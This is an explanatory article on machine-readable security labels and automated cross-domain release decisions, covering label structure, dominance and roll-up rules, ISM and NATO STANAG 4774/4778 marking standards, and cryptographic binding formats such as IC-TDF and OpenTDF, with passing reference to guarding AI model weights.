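# Machine-readable security labels and automated release decisions, from classified networks to AI model weights

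## What is a security label, and why would a release decision depend on one?

A security label is short, structured metadata that states the sensitivity of a data object such as a file, a message or a database record. Armed forces and government departments have long stamped the same information on paper documents, with words such as "SECRET" or "RESTRICTED". When the label is machine-readable, software at the edge of a protected network can use it to decide whether a file may leave, so no one has to read the file first.

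The need arises because a network for secret data seldom holds only secret data. It can also contain unclassified, restricted and confidential information (Haakseth, 2012, *SOA Pilot 2011*, a report of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, FFI). People on less sensitive networks may be cleared for that information and have a use for it, but have no way to reach it. In the report's military trial scenario, the headquarters worked on a Mission Secret network. The soldiers' portable equipment was on a Mission Restricted network because such equipment is hard to protect and easy to lose, but the soldiers needed position data on friendly units from the secret network.

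To move material from a secret network to another network, a reviewer usually reads it on the secret side, copies it to a disc or memory stick and carries it to a computer on the other side. Haakseth describes this as very slow and open to human error. In a study for the Danish air force in 1982 and 1983, the Danish company Christian Rovsing recorded a firm requirement for electronic transfer between systems of different classification. People were then meeting that requirement by transferring material manually or by ignoring the possible security problems. Thirty years later, Gjertsen (2013), in *Concept for trusted binding of metadata to data*, still described physical separation and manual review as the traditional method.

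### Domains, guards and release policies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) defines a security domain as a system, or group of networked systems, that operates under one consistent security policy and one organisation's control. When two domains are connected, the more sensitive one is called the high side and the less sensitive one the low side. An enclave is a domain within a larger domain. One example would be an AI laboratory's weight enclave, an isolated zone for the systems with direct access to protected model weights.

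Moving data up, from low to high, does not threaten secrecy, and a data diode (a device that passes data in one direction only) can automate it. Moving data down requires a decision about each object. A guard is a gateway that inspects each object and releases, edits or blocks it. It applies a release policy, which an operator can write as a label, the highest one that may go out. In Haakseth's prototype, a message qualified for release if its label belonged to the same policy as the operator's label and its level was no higher. If the operator's label is Mission Restricted, the guard releases a restricted position report but not a secret one.

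A gateway could use tests other than labels. Some guards accept only one fixed message format, but Haakseth notes that these serve few purposes and that every change to them requires a costly new certification. Nordbotten, Mancini and colleagues (2015), in *Information sharing across security domains*, compared diodes, manual review, simple filters and guards, and found that guards which base their decisions partly on labels are the most general solution for automatic transfer in both directions. They would still keep domains apart unless there is a real need to connect them, and they prefer a diode wherever data only needs to flow upward. They also argue that a label-based guard protects significantly better than a simple filter against an insider or malware on the high side, provided that the labels are correct.

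### What a label contains

A label traditionally has three parts: a policy, a level and a set of categories.

The policy identifies the set of rules that give the rest of the label its meaning. StJohns (2009), in *Common Architecture Label IPv6 Security Option (CALIPSO)*, a specification for labeling network packets, explains that "SECRET" is not meaningful by itself. Deciding who may receive the data also requires knowing whether it belongs to the US Department of Defense, NATO or a commercial firm. Two labels under different policies therefore cannot be compared unless the owners of the policies agree on an exchange and publish a table of equivalents.

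The level is a position on an ordered scale, such as UNCLASSIFIED, RESTRICTED, CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET. A clearance for one level covers every level below it.

Categories make finer distinctions than levels. A restrictive category narrows the audience. NATO's ATOMAL category, for example, limits data to people cleared for atomic information. A permissive category opens the data to those it names. Isode, a vendor of messaging software, publishes a sample label that follows the policy of CWIX 2025, a military interoperability exercise. The label's policy identifier is CWIX25, its level is SECRET, and its one category is the permissive "Releasable To" with the value AUS, for Australia.

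### Dominance, and the rule for combining labels

For levels and restrictive categories, one rule settles whether data may move. Data with the label (L1, C1), where L1 is the level and C1 the set of categories, may flow to a place with the label (L2, C2) if

L1 ≤ L2 and C1 ⊆ C2.

The destination's level must be at least as high as the data's, and its categories must include all of the data's categories. When both hold, the destination's label dominates the data's label. StJohns gives the example of a small company with the categories FINANCE and R&D. Suppose the company has a network at (SECRET, {FINANCE}) and four files are waiting to enter it.

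| Label on the file | Level test | Category test | May it enter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (CONFIDENTIAL, no categories) | passes | passes | yes |
| (SECRET, {FINANCE}) | passes | passes | yes |
| (CONFIDENTIAL, {R&D}) | passes | fails | no |
| (TOP SECRET, {FINANCE}) | fails | passes | no |

The file labeled (CONFIDENTIAL, {R&D}) has a lower level than the network but still may not enter it, because nobody has established that the network's users should see research data. Neither label dominates the other, so the two are incomparable. A release policy that consists of one "highest" label therefore permits only what that label dominates, and blocks some material with a lower level.

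When a program merges data from two sources, the result needs a label too. In *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu (1993) gives the result the higher of the two levels and the union of the two sets of categories. If an analyst combines the file at (CONFIDENTIAL, {R&D}) with the one at (SECRET, {FINANCE}), the new file gets the label (SECRET, {FINANCE, R&D}). This is the lowest label that dominates both of the originals, so the new file is exactly as restricted as its sources require. Combining data therefore never lowers a label. The analyst's new file cannot enter the network in the table, although one of its sources could.

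The number of possible labels grows quickly, because n categories can form 2ⁿ sets. In practice, organisations use few of them. Sandhu cites a scheme modelled on common military practice, with four levels and eight categories, in which 21 of the 1,024 possible labels were in use.

### Release lists work the other way

Adding a restrictive category to a label shrinks the audience, but adding a name to a release list, such as "releasable to Norway and Germany", enlarges it. A recipient qualifies by being on the list. When data with different release lists are combined, the new list contains only the names that appear on all of them.

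If one report is releasable to Norway, Germany and Britain, and another to Germany and France, a summary that draws on both may go only to Germany, the one country on both lists. Taking the union of the lists, as one does with restrictive categories, would give Norway and Britain material from the second report and France material from the first. If the second report were releasable only to France, the intersection of the lists would be empty and the summary could go to none of the four countries. Similarly, the US Defense Security Service instructs that when some portions of a document carry a release list ("REL TO") and others carry NOFORN, which bars release to foreign nationals, the banner for the whole document must read NOFORN.

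The two kinds of category also differ in what happens when somebody forgets one. In Oracle's sample label definitions for its labelling software, classified data is not releasable to a country until someone adds the word for that country. Under such a convention, forgetting a release entry keeps the data from a legitimate recipient, whereas forgetting a restrictive category lets the data through to people who should not have it.

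StJohns describes a way for software to handle release lists with the ordinary dominance test. Each community gets one bit, which is 0 if the data may go to that community and 1 if it may not, so each 1 acts as a restrictive category. With four communities A, B, C and D, data releasable to A and C has the bits 0101, and data releasable only to B has 1011. Combining the two by the usual union gives 1111, releasable to nobody, which is correct because no community is on both lists.

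The trick works less well for people who belong to several communities. StJohns gives the example of Jane Doe, who belongs to both A and B. If a document marked "Releasable A" is on paper, she may read it. In the electronic version her bits are 00, which dominate only 00, so she can read documents releasable to both communities but not those releasable to A alone. Some organisations get round this by giving such users several parallel clearances. Users have found the arrangement tolerable but not ideal, and StJohns believes it errs on the safe side.

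### Why a strict rule blocks everything, and what system high does to labels

Dominance defines the permitted flows, but a computer system also needs rules to enforce them on its programs. Bell and LaPadula laid the mathematical groundwork for the best-known set of rules in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), and their later work completed the set. In plain words, the Bell-LaPadula model has two rules. "No read up" means a program running at one level may not read data from a higher level, and "no write down" means it may not write data to a lower one.

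Sandhu explains that the second rule is needed because information can pass from anything a program reads to anything it writes, and without knowing the program's inner workings, one has to assume that it does. A word processor that has opened a secret plan might copy part of it into an unclassified letter, through a fault or because somebody has tampered with the program. A person with a secret clearance must still be able to write unclassified letters. In a system that keeps levels apart internally, the writer can log in at a lower level, where the program has no access to the plan. This isn't possible on a network that runs everything at one level.

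Applied strictly, the model forbids all data flow from a high domain to a low one, even a harmless position report. Haakseth considers this unworkable in practice, and the literature treats release as an exception. Sandhu describes a policy that lets data go from high to low only through a sanitising process, and notes that people usually handle such cases outside the lattice, the mathematical structure formed by ordering labels by dominance. StJohns writes that a downgrade (a change to a less restrictive label) normally requires a person with the right privilege to check the data and relabel it by hand, and that products following the specification must leave automatic downgrading off by default.

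When a guard passes a RESTRICTED report from a secret network to a restricted one, the report keeps its label, so the guard does not downgrade anything. But under the strict rule, the report would have been labelled SECRET because it came from a secret network. Whether the release is safe therefore depends on who or what labelled the report RESTRICTED, and on what grounds.

Most military systems offer weak grounds for trusting a label because they run at "system high", which means that everything on a system is treated as equal in sensitivity to the most sensitive data there. The alternative is a multi-level secure system, which keeps a reliable label on every object as it is processed. Gjertsen reports that few such systems have been certified and that they are expensive to evaluate, and he expects most military systems to stay at system high. On a system-high secret network, any automatic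 label must be SECRET, and an operator must deliberately assign any lower label. The ordinary applications on such a network have also never had to show that they keep levels apart, so a document that someone marks as restricted may contain secret content that nobody noticed.

Labelling data SECRET by default is cautious, but it makes the labels uninformative. Oracle's *Compartmented Mode Workstation Labeling* acknowledges that access-control labels sometimes overstate the data's sensitivity, and it describes a second kind of label for the actual sensitivity. *Automatic Security Classification by Machine Learning for Cross-Domain Information Exchange* (Hammer, Kongsgård and colleagues, 2015) reports that most data in a defence network has no label and that people find labelling it laborious. If all data were either unlabelled or SECRET by default, a guard would release nothing to a restricted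 network. Somebody has to mark data down before the guard is useful, so much of the work that the reviewer with the memory stick used to do now happens when the data is labelled.

### Three conditions for relying on a label

An automated release is sound only if the label is correct, the label stays with the data, and the guard enforces it.

A guard that works correctly will still release the wrong data if the label is wrong. For example, if an officer attaches a secret annex to a position report but leaves the label at RESTRICTED, a guard that allows RESTRICTED data through will release the annex too.

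The label must also stay with the data through copying, storage and editing. If someone can move a RESTRICTED label from a weather report to a war plan, marking the original documents correctly does not protect the plan. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says multi-level systems are difficult and expensive partly because they must preserve the integrity and origin of the tags for the life of the information.

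Enforcement means that the guard is the only route out, applies the release policy to every object, and blocks whatever the policy does not expressly allow. Blocking by default is one of the centre's basic principles for any connection between domains.

The three are not equally hard to meet. *Data Leakage Prevention for Secure Cross-Domain Information Exchange* (Kongsgård, Nordbotten and colleagues, 2017) argues that engineers can build guards with high assurance, but that it is much harder to be equally sure the labels are correct. Nordbotten and colleagues had already made a similar distinction between correctness and authenticity. Cryptography can establish that a label is authentic, but they regard making sure the label was right in the first place as the more fundamental problem. A valid signature over the officer's report and its RESTRICTED label would confirm that nobody had altered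 either since the signing, but the secret annex would still be released with the report.

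## How do marking standards turn classification rules into data a machine can check?

In the US intelligence agencies, a document's author first decides how sensitive it is by consulting a classification guide, which sets the level for particular kinds of information. The author then writes the result on the document as a marking. Marking standards cover only this second step, and people still have to interpret the guide. The standards define the fields of a label, the values each field may hold and which combinations are valid, so that software can read a marking and check it.

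The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, separates deciding how information is classified from marking it. ODNI's *Classification and Control Markings System* (Intelligence Community Directive 710, 2009) forbids agencies to use the official register of markings in place of the classification guide.

### The fields of a US label

ODNI's Information Security Markings (ISM) specification defines how to write markings in XML, a text format that puts data between named tags. According to ODNI's *Information Security Marking Metadata*, the specification links the government-wide marking rules and the intelligence community's own register to the software that has to apply them. It dates from the late 1990s and has changed its name several times. Route Fifty's *ODNI issues new metadata standards* (2008) described an early version with separate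 elements for a document's overall marking, its declassification and its portions.

Directive 710 made this metadata compulsory for every document sent over automated systems. It also gave agencies one year after a planned revision of the register to make their dissemination systems reject anything that did not follow it. Old documents could keep their markings until somebody reused them, so an archive may hold files that a current system would reject.

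The latest public release on ODNI's archived page is V2021-NOVr2022-NOV. A third party's copy of the files for programmers, marquetools' *ism*, has a later number, 20230609, which does not appear on that page.

The *JSON Information Security Marking Standard* adapts ISM for the US Department of Defense and for JSON, a data format common in web services. Its main fields closely follow those of ISM:

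| Field | What it holds | Sample values |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | the highest level in the document or portion | U, C, S, TS |
| Owner | the government or organisation with authority over the marking | USA |
| Compartments | control systems for especially sensitive sources or programmes | SI (special intelligence) |
| Dissemination controls | limits on distribution, or permission to widen it | NF (no foreign nationals), REL (releasable to) |
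| Country lists | the countries or groups to which a control applies | AUS, GBR, FVEY |

Classified data must have a classification and an owner, but every field is optional for unclassified data with no limits on distribution. A guard therefore cannot determine whether an unlabeled file is unrestricted or somebody forgot to mark it.

Each field takes its values from a controlled vocabulary, a list of permitted codes. Britain's code is GBR and Ukraine's is UKR, so software can reject "UK" instead of guessing which country the author meant. For some compartments, the vocabulary gives a pattern instead of a list, such as "SI" followed by a hyphen and three capital letters.

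A value can be on the permitted list and still be wrong in context. The list of levels includes R for RESTRICTED, which makes sense on a document from a foreign government that uses that level. It is an error on a document owned by the USA alone, because Directive 710 allows only CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET on classified information. Software can find this kind of error only by checking the level and owner fields together.

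### Portion marks, banner lines and roll-up

A portion is a part of a document, usually a paragraph, that has its own marking. The banner line gives the document's overall marking. Directive 710 requires portion marks on every document that needs control markings. It also requires the overall marking to be the most protective one when portions have different release markings.

Consider a US report with two paragraphs. The first is CONFIDENTIAL and releasable to the USA, Australia and the UK. The second is SECRET and releasable to the USA and the UK. In a simplified notation, which is not valid ISM, the labels look like this:

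```
report         level=SECRET        owner=USA  release=GBR,USA
  paragraph 1  level=CONFIDENTIAL  owner=USA  release=AUS,GBR,USA
  paragraph 2  level=SECRET        owner=USA  release=GBR,USA
```

Software can work out the first line from the other two, a process called roll-up. The rules for combining labels give the higher level, SECRET, and the intersection of the release lists:

{AUS, GBR, USA} ∩ {GBR, USA} = {GBR, USA}

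The banner then reads "SECRET//REL TO USA, GBR". ODNI's *Rollup Guidance for ISM* automates the calculation with a stylesheet, a program that transforms XML documents.

The report's first paragraph can be released to Australia, even though the report as a whole cannot. Because that paragraph has its own label, software can extract and send it. If the report had only a banner, someone would have to read the text to find out which parts could be released.

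Roll-up becomes harder when a release list names a group of countries. Suppose the report gains a third paragraph, marked CONFIDENTIAL and releasable to FVEY, the code for the Five Eyes (the USA, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). A program that compares codes as plain text finds no match between "FVEY" and "GBR, USA", and wrongly marks the report as not releasable to the UK. To avoid this error, it must first replace the group code with the codes of its members. The public list gives the meaning of two group codes in the JSON standard, APFS and SPAA, only as "Suppressed". Software with only the public list cannot expand them, so the cautious course is to treat them as permitting release to no one.

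If the third paragraph had no release marking, a poorly written program might ignore that paragraph when combining the lists and leave the report releasable to the UK. Directive 710 requires explicit foreign-release markings on classified information, so a validator can justifiably reject the omission.

Some markings leave the decision to a person. RELIDO, for example, means that designated officials decide on foreign release. If a paragraph is marked "REL TO USA, GBR/RELIDO", software can determine that Britain may receive it, but an official must decide about any other country.

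### Need-to-know metadata

A person with the right clearance and nationality may still have no reason to see a document. ISM therefore comes with need-to-know (NTK) metadata, which describes further conditions for access, such as membership in a particular investigation. ODNI's *Whitelist Guidance for ISM* explains that the data's creator or provider must be able to specify how a system can establish need to know, in a form that supports automated access.

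The Access Rights and Handling (ARH) container is an XML element that holds both the markings and the need-to-know attributes, so a program that decides on access can find them in one place.

The program also needs facts about the recipient. ODNI's *Access Control Encoding Specification for Information Security Markings* maps a label's dissemination fields to a person's attributes, or to the accreditation of what it calls a non-person entity, such as a computer system. The whitelist guidance covers how to check whether a system is authorised to handle the markings on a given document. Even if the label is accurate, an error in the recipient's record can lead to a wrong decision. For example, if a directory still lists someone as a member of an investigation she left last year, the program will give her access.

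### NATO's label leaves the policy open

NATO's counterpart is STANAG 4774, a standardisation agreement first published in 2017. It sets the structure of a label but lets each organisation supply its own levels and categories.

| | ISM | STANAG 4774 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | the US marking system | any policy, which the label identifies |
| Levels | a fixed list of codes | the levels that the policy defines |
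| Restrictions and releases | separate fields for compartments, controls and lists | general-purpose categories of three types |
| Rules for comparison | companion specifications from ODNI | a policy file |
| Format | XML, with a JSON adaptation | XML, JSON or CBOR (a compact binary format) |

A NATO label identifies its policy by both a readable name and a globally unique identifier, so software can tell two organisations' policies apart even if both are called "Restricted Projects". The label also gives one classification and any number of categories, which can be restrictive, permissive or informational. Informational categories are for the reader and do not affect access.

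The label also records its creation date and can include a review date. The sample label that Isode (2025) published for the CWIX exercise dates from April 2025 and is due for review in April 2034. The standard allows for a successor label, which replaces the current one at a stated time. For example, a plan could be SECRET until an operation begins and RESTRICTED afterwards. A guard that acted on a successor label would need a clock that nobody on the high side could set forward.

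Because the policy is separate from the format, organisations outside government can use the same format with their own policies. Isode's *Creating and Managing a Security Label Policy* describes the company's own policy, whose only significant level is CONFIDENTIAL. Confidential messages may go to staff and to partners who have signed a non-disclosure agreement. The restrictive category "Internal" keeps a message within the company, and the informational category "Sensitive" has no effect on who receives it. An AI laboratory could write its own policy in the same way.

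### The policy file

STANAG 4774 leaves the levels and categories to each policy, so software needs a separate Security Policy Information File (SPIF) to interpret a label. The SPIF defines which labels are valid, how to display them on screens and printed pages, and how to compare a label with a clearance. Before the NATO standard, Recommendation X.841 from the United Nations telecommunications agency (ITU, 2000) specified a label, a policy file and a clearance together.

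A clearance in the NATO format looks much like a label, except that it lists every classification its holder may see, whereas a label has only one. Suppose a document is SECRET, has the restrictive category ATOMAL, is releasable to Australia or New Zealand, and has the informational category "Sensitive". The check then runs as follows:

1. The reader's clearance must list SECRET.
2. It must include ATOMAL. If the label had several restrictive values, the clearance would need all of them.
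3. It must include Australia or New Zealand. One match is enough, because the category is permissive.
4. The software ignores "Sensitive".

The policy file can also forbid combinations of markings. In Harrier, Isode's messaging client, an author who selects SECRET under the CWIX 2025 policy cannot choose some entries on the release list.

Anyone who can change the policy file can change the effect of every label that depends on it. If an administrator changed ATOMAL from restrictive to informational, the labels on existing documents would stay the same, but software using the altered file would stop restricting access to atomic information. Checking the labels for tampering would not reveal the change, so the file needs separate protection. For example, the ISM package from marquetools, which uses a different set of rule files, stores a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, and a program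 that uses the package will not build if a single byte has changed.

Policy files are less standardised than labels. Isode uses an industry format called Open XML SPIF and reports that tests at CWIX 2025 exposed problems in version 2.1. Isode is moving to version 3.0 and expects NATO to base a standard on it.

Some gateways avoid the full comparison. Isode's guard for military messages accepts a message only if its label exactly matches one on a list of permitted labels. The check is simple, but the list has to contain every combination that may pass, and Isode considers the method unmanageable for most other purposes.

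### Translating labels between nations

When a message crosses from one nation's network to another's, the receiving software may not have the sender's policy. The usual solution is an equivalence, an entry in the policy file that maps a value in one policy to a value in another. For a gateway, the administrator starts with the destination's policy file and adds entries for incoming labels. Isode lets administrators map classifications and categories separately, either to translate labels at a boundary or to let a server with a national policy also handle NATO labels.

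Some classification levels have no exact equivalent in another system. NATO has a RESTRICTED level, but the US system, under Directive 710, has no such level for classified information. An administrator mapping NATO RESTRICTED to a US level can choose CONFIDENTIAL, which overstates the sensitivity, or UNCLASSIFIED with a handling control, which risks understating it. If the gateway raises the label to CONFIDENTIAL and a second gateway later sends the document back, the document may return as NATO CONFIDENTIAL, which would exclude some people who could read the original. Mapping a level too low would be worse, because a single wrong entry could lower the label on every document that passed through.

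The sender can avoid relying on the recipient's mapping by attaching alternative labels, one for each policy. STANAG 4778, the companion standard for attaching labels to data, allows several labels on an object. A Norwegian officer could mark a report under both the Norwegian and the NATO policy, and each recipient would use the label its software can process. The officer, who knows the content, translates the marking, so no administrator has to do so in advance for all documents. But the two labels might disagree, so recipients need a rule for which governs. Taking the stricter one would be safe, but software can determine which is stricter only if it has a mapping between the policies.

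### How far the standards are in use

NATO uses STANAG 4774 in planning and purchasing. It lists the standard in a profile for Federated Mission Networking, a programme for connecting the networks of allied forces. NATO's communications and information agency also included it among the documents for bidders in a procurement (NCIA, 2023). NATO's catalogue of security products lists a service that creates and verifies the labels (*SDoT Labelling Service 2*). These sources establish that NATO expects suppliers to support the standard, but they don't show how much of NATO's data is labelled.

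The more recent evidence comes mainly from a vendor. Isode's paper, updated in March 2026, reports interoperability tests at CWIX 2025 and describes NATO as moving towards a mandate. Isode's *XMPP and Security Labels* (2026) reports that the labels are starting to appear in XMPP, the chat protocol that NATO uses, and Isode expects them to replace an older format there. Kille, Isode's chief executive, sees both NATO and the Five Eyes moving towards data-centric security, in which controls attached to the data determine who has access. Isode sells products for this market, so its forecasts deserve some caution. Its test reports are more useful because they include failures, such as the problems with the policy file.

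US defence data policy has called for security metadata for over a decade. An instruction from the Department of Defense (2015) stated that electronic data intended for sharing should at least include metadata on its classification, markings, disclosure and handling rules. On its page about preparing data for AI, the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office now refers its data managers to a general *DoD Metadata Guidance* and to minimum metadata requirements for the department's data catalogue.

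A common labelling practice has been slower to develop in the US defence department. After the Trump administration renamed it the Department of War, the trade publication MeriTalk reported that the department still lacked a unified approach to tagging, whereas the intelligence community had mature standards. The CDAO and the department's zero-trust office, which works on systems that do not grant access just because a user is inside the network, were writing department-wide guidance on tagging and labelling. ISM would therefore give an AI laboratory a more settled standard to copy than defence practice as a whole.

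### What validation catches and misses

An ISM label is validated in two stages. A schema first checks its structure, including whether the required fields are present and each value is in the vocabulary. Rules written in a language called Schematron then check relations between fields and values.

DDMSence's *Power Tip*, part of the documentation for a software library that handles defence metadata, gives an example of the second stage. It changes the owner field of a valid sample record to "USA AUS". Both codes are in the vocabulary, but rule ISM-ID-00100 requires them in the order of the official list, so the validator reports that AUS is out of place. The error is trivial, but it shows how exact the rules are. The same technique can catch more dangerous faults, such as a document marked both NOFORN and releasable to Britain, or a CONFIDENTIAL banner above a SECRET paragraph.

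The DDMSence library only reports such an error and leaves the record usable, so the programmer has to decide what happens next. The rules prevent a release only if the guard blocks files that fail them.

Checking each field of a label separately can miss contradictions between them. One sample label in Isode's paper has the classification SECRET, but the text to be shown on screen reads "CWIX-UNCLASSIFIED REL TO AUS". This is presumably a mistake in the illustration, but in a real system, a guard reading the classification field would treat the message as secret while its human recipient believed it was unclassified. Software can find the conflict by regenerating the display text from the policy file and comparing it with the text in the label.

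A false label passes all these tests if it is internally consistent. Suppose someone mistakenly marks the second paragraph of the two-paragraph report CONFIDENTIAL and releasable to Australia, the UK and the USA. Every code is valid and no two fields conflict. Roll-up then produces the banner "CONFIDENTIAL//REL TO USA, AUS, GBR", which agrees with both paragraphs, and a guard that permits this label will send the secret paragraph to Australia. The JSON standard explicitly leaves correct marking to the data owner. Comparing the paragraph's text with the classification guide would reveal the mistake, but the validation rules test only the markings.

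## How is a label bound to data, and what does the binding prove?

A guard has to check which label belongs to which file, and whether anyone has changed either of them since the label's author put them together. The link between label and data is called a binding. It can be as simple as a file name written next to a label, but then anyone who can edit the file name or the label can give the file a different label. A binding with a digital signature lets software detect such a change.

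### Where to put the label

The author can write the label into the file. Haakseth notes that a program can then easily find the label, and there is no doubt about which one applies. But the file format must have room for a label, and many formats don't. A change to the label's own format may also force a redesign of the file format.

A file can instead hold a reference to a label stored elsewhere. Adding a second label then takes only a second reference, but this still changes the file. Alternatively, the label can hold a reference to the file. That leaves the file unchanged, but every type of metadata then needs a field for the reference, and older types and the systems that use them may be hard to change.

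Another option is to put the data inside a larger structure, called a wrapper. Haakseth advises against embedding data in a label, because this makes it very difficult to add new types of metadata later. A wrapper designed from the start to hold many types of metadata avoids this problem, and the US intelligence agencies use one. However, a program written for the original file format has to unwrap the data first.

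The NATO research group behind STANAG 4778 chose a separate binding object, a third item that points to both the data and the label. The group, whose members came from nine NATO nations, a NATO agency and Finland, wanted one method for any type of data and any type of metadata. With a separate object, neither the data nor the label has to change, but there is one more item to store and track. Haakseth notes that the design leaves later standards to settle where to keep the three items, how to retrieve them, and how to ensure that only one binding applies to a file.

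### Loose and cryptographic binding

A loose binding only records which label goes with which data. A cryptographic binding, which Haakseth also calls a strong binding, adds a digital signature so that software can detect tampering. Loose bindings may be enough for some uses, such as displaying a marking to readers, but the guard in Haakseth's trial accepted only signed bindings.

A signature depends on a hash, a short value that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash. The signer encodes the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

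The signature protects only what the signer includes in it. Suppose an officer on a secret network has a canteen menu labelled RESTRICTED and a war plan labelled SECRET, and her software signs the labels but not the files (the hashes here are invented and shortened):

```
file       hash of file   label        signature covers
menu.txt   7c1e           RESTRICTED   label only
plan.txt   52b9           SECRET       label only
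```

A malicious program copies the menu's label and signature onto the plan. The guard computes the hash of the RESTRICTED label. The signature matches because nobody has altered the label, so the guard releases the plan.

Signing each file and each label separately does not help, because the plan and the label from the menu would each still have a valid signature, but neither signature would link the two. If the officer's software signs the menu and its label together, the signature covers the menu's hash, 7c1e. When the label is moved to the plan, the guard computes the plan's hash, 52b9, finds a mismatch and blocks the plan.

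When a message has several parts, the signature must cover the binding statement as well as the data and labels. The sample message in Haakseth's appendix contains three position reports at three different levels, and each binding connects a label to a report by an identifier such as "BodyElem-1". If a signature covered the reports and labels but not the bindings, an attacker could bind the lowest label to the most sensitive report and the signature would still verify. The sample prevents this with a single signature over the whole message.

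| What the signatures cover | Moving the menu's label to the plan | Swapping labels within one message |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | undetected | undetected |
| Data and labels, each signed separately | undetected | undetected |
| Data and labels together, without the pointers | detected | undetected |
| Data, labels and pointers together | detected | detected |

### Signing and checking, step by step

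To create a cryptographic binding, the signing software takes three steps:

1. It computes a hash of the data, one of the label and one of the binding statement.
2. It signs the three hashes together with the private key.
3. It attaches the signature and a certificate, a document in which a certificate authority confirms who holds the matching public key.

In symbols, with H for the hash function and ‖ for joining values end to end, the signature is

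S = Sign(private key, H(data) ‖ H(label) ‖ H(binding)).

The recipient then makes these checks:

1. Compute the three hashes again from the received items, and compare them with the signed ones.
2. Check the signature with the public key in the certificate.
3. Check that a trusted authority issued the certificate and that it has not expired.
4. Check that the authority has not revoked the certificate, for instance after a theft of the private key.

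Haakseth's sample uses the XML signature standard, which differs slightly from this outline. It computes one hash over the entire message except the signature. Two XML files can have the same content but list attributes in a different order, so the software first converts the message to a standard form. The signature covers this form, so harmless differences in layout do not break it. The program that acts on the message must also read the same part that the signature check covered, because attackers can exploit a mismatch through a technique called signature wrapping.

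The sample also shows why the certificate needs its own check. Its certificate has an expiry date of 5 May 2010, nearly two years before the report came out. Checking the signature alone would not reveal that it had expired. FFI's guard could stop messages with expired or revoked certificates, but the researchers left certificate validation off during the 2011 trial for simplicity. An operational guard with the same setting would accept labels signed with a stolen key even after the owner had reported the theft.

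Revocation is harder to check on an isolated network, because the guard needs a recent list of withdrawn certificates and someone has to bring it in. If a thief steals a key on Tuesday, the guard's operators may want to keep accepting labels that the owner signed on Monday. But the thief can set a computer's clock back and sign with Monday's date. To tell the owner's labels from the thief's, the guard needs a timestamp from a service that the thief does not control.

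A valid certificate also doesn't establish that its holder is authorized to assign labels. The holder named in the sample certificate is "nffi-client", which appears to be a program that handles position data. A guard needs a separate list of which key holders may assign which labels, because otherwise any program with a certificate from a trusted certificate authority could mark a war plan RESTRICTED.

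### STANAG 4778 and its profiles

NATO's *Metadata Binding Mechanism* (2017), which contains the STANAG 4778 standard, is meant to keep bindings consistent across organisations and throughout the life of the information. It also provides a common way to describe bindings of different types and strengths.

In the research group's proposal for the standard, a container holds one or more bindings. Each binding has at least one data item and at least one metadata item, included either in full or by reference. All of a binding's metadata applies to all of its data, so a single binding can put one label on fifty files. Separate bindings can put different labels on different sections of one document.

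The digital signature in NATO's binding format, STANAG 4778, is optional. The format's entry in the official register of internet file types, kept by the Internet Assigned Numbers Authority (IANA), describes the signature as an element "that may be used if required". A product can therefore follow the standard and still produce only loose bindings, so a buyer who wants protection against tampering has to ask for the signature specifically.

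According to the same entry, a binding may contain links to data stored elsewhere, which software has to follow to interpret the binding. If the signature covers a link but not a hash of the linked file, someone can replace the file without invalidating the signature.

Because the general standard leaves so much open, NATO has a companion document, ADatP-4778.2, with profiles for several formats and protocols. Each profile specifies where the binding goes and how software should read it. The two that matter most to Isode are for SMTP, the email protocol, and XMPP, the chat protocol. An ordinary signature in S/MIME, a common standard for secure email, covers only the body of a message, so someone could change a label in the header without invalidating the signature. Isode's messaging client, Harrier, uses S/MIME but includes the message header in the signature.

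STANAG 4778 does not itself encrypt anything, so a guard can read both the data and the label, as can anyone else who obtains the file. Other systems have to enforce the label.

### The Trusted Data Format

The US intelligence community's format, IC-TDF, is a wrapper. ODNI's *Document and Media Exploitation*, a specification for encoding information from captured documents and devices, uses IC-TDF and describes its two basic structures. A trusted data object consists of a payload (the data) and assertions (statements about the payload). A trusted data collection groups several of these objects.

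Security markings are one kind of assertion, and a community can define others without changing the payload. ODNI's *Cross Domain System Manifest Assertion* defines one for systems that move data between domains. ODNI's *Cross Domain System Manifest TDF* describes a version of the wrapper that companies can use on unclassified networks and that can later become a full IC-TDF object elsewhere. A contractor could package data this way before it enters a government network, so the recipient would not have to repackage it from scratch.

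The producer of an IC-TDF object can sign an assertion together with the payload and can also encrypt the payload, but neither is required. A guard that receives the object therefore has to check which assertions are signed and whether each signature covers the payload, as with a STANAG 4778 binding.

### Zero Trust Data Format and OpenTDF

The Zero Trust Data Format (ZTDF) also builds encryption into its design. OpenTDF, an open-source project that implements ZTDF and grew out of work at the security company Virtru, describes it as an open standard for binding an access policy to a data object so that the policy travels with the data. The project derived its format from the XML specification for TDF but writes the metadata in JSON.

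An OpenTDF file has two components, an encrypted payload and a manifest, which contains everything a recipient needs to request the key. Protecting and opening a file works like this:

1. The sender's software encrypts the file with a data key.
2. It writes a policy that states which attributes a recipient must have, such as a nationality or a clearance.
3. It computes an HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key, from the policy and the data key.
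4. It encrypts the data key so that only a key access server can recover it, and puts the result in the manifest with the policy and the HMAC.
5. The recipient's software sends these items to the server. The server recovers the data key, computes the HMAC again and compares the two values.
6. If they match and the recipient satisfies the policy, the server releases the key.

Suppose the officer protects her menu and her plan in this way. If an attacker edits the plan's policy to admit more people, the HMAC no longer matches, and the attacker cannot compute a new one without the data key. Copying the menu's policy and HMAC to the plan also fails, because each file has its own data key.

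The first four steps need no connection to the server, so someone in the field can protect a file offline. Because every recipient must ask the server for the key, the server can log each request, and the owner can refuse access after the file has left the organisation. Refusing access doesn't stop a recipient who has already decrypted the file and saved a copy. Two organisations can also share control of a file by each running a key server for it.

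OpenTDF also supports very large files. The manifest includes information for checking a file's integrity as it streams in, so a recipient can start checking before the whole file has arrived.

OpenTDF describes its policy binding as using "public key-based signatures", but the code uses an HMAC, as shown in a draft change by the developer biscoe916, *fix(tdf): align policy binding encoding with spec, keep legacy compat* (2026). The software had been writing the HMAC in a different encoding from the one in the specification. The draft would correct this, and the key server would accept both encodings so that older files would still open.

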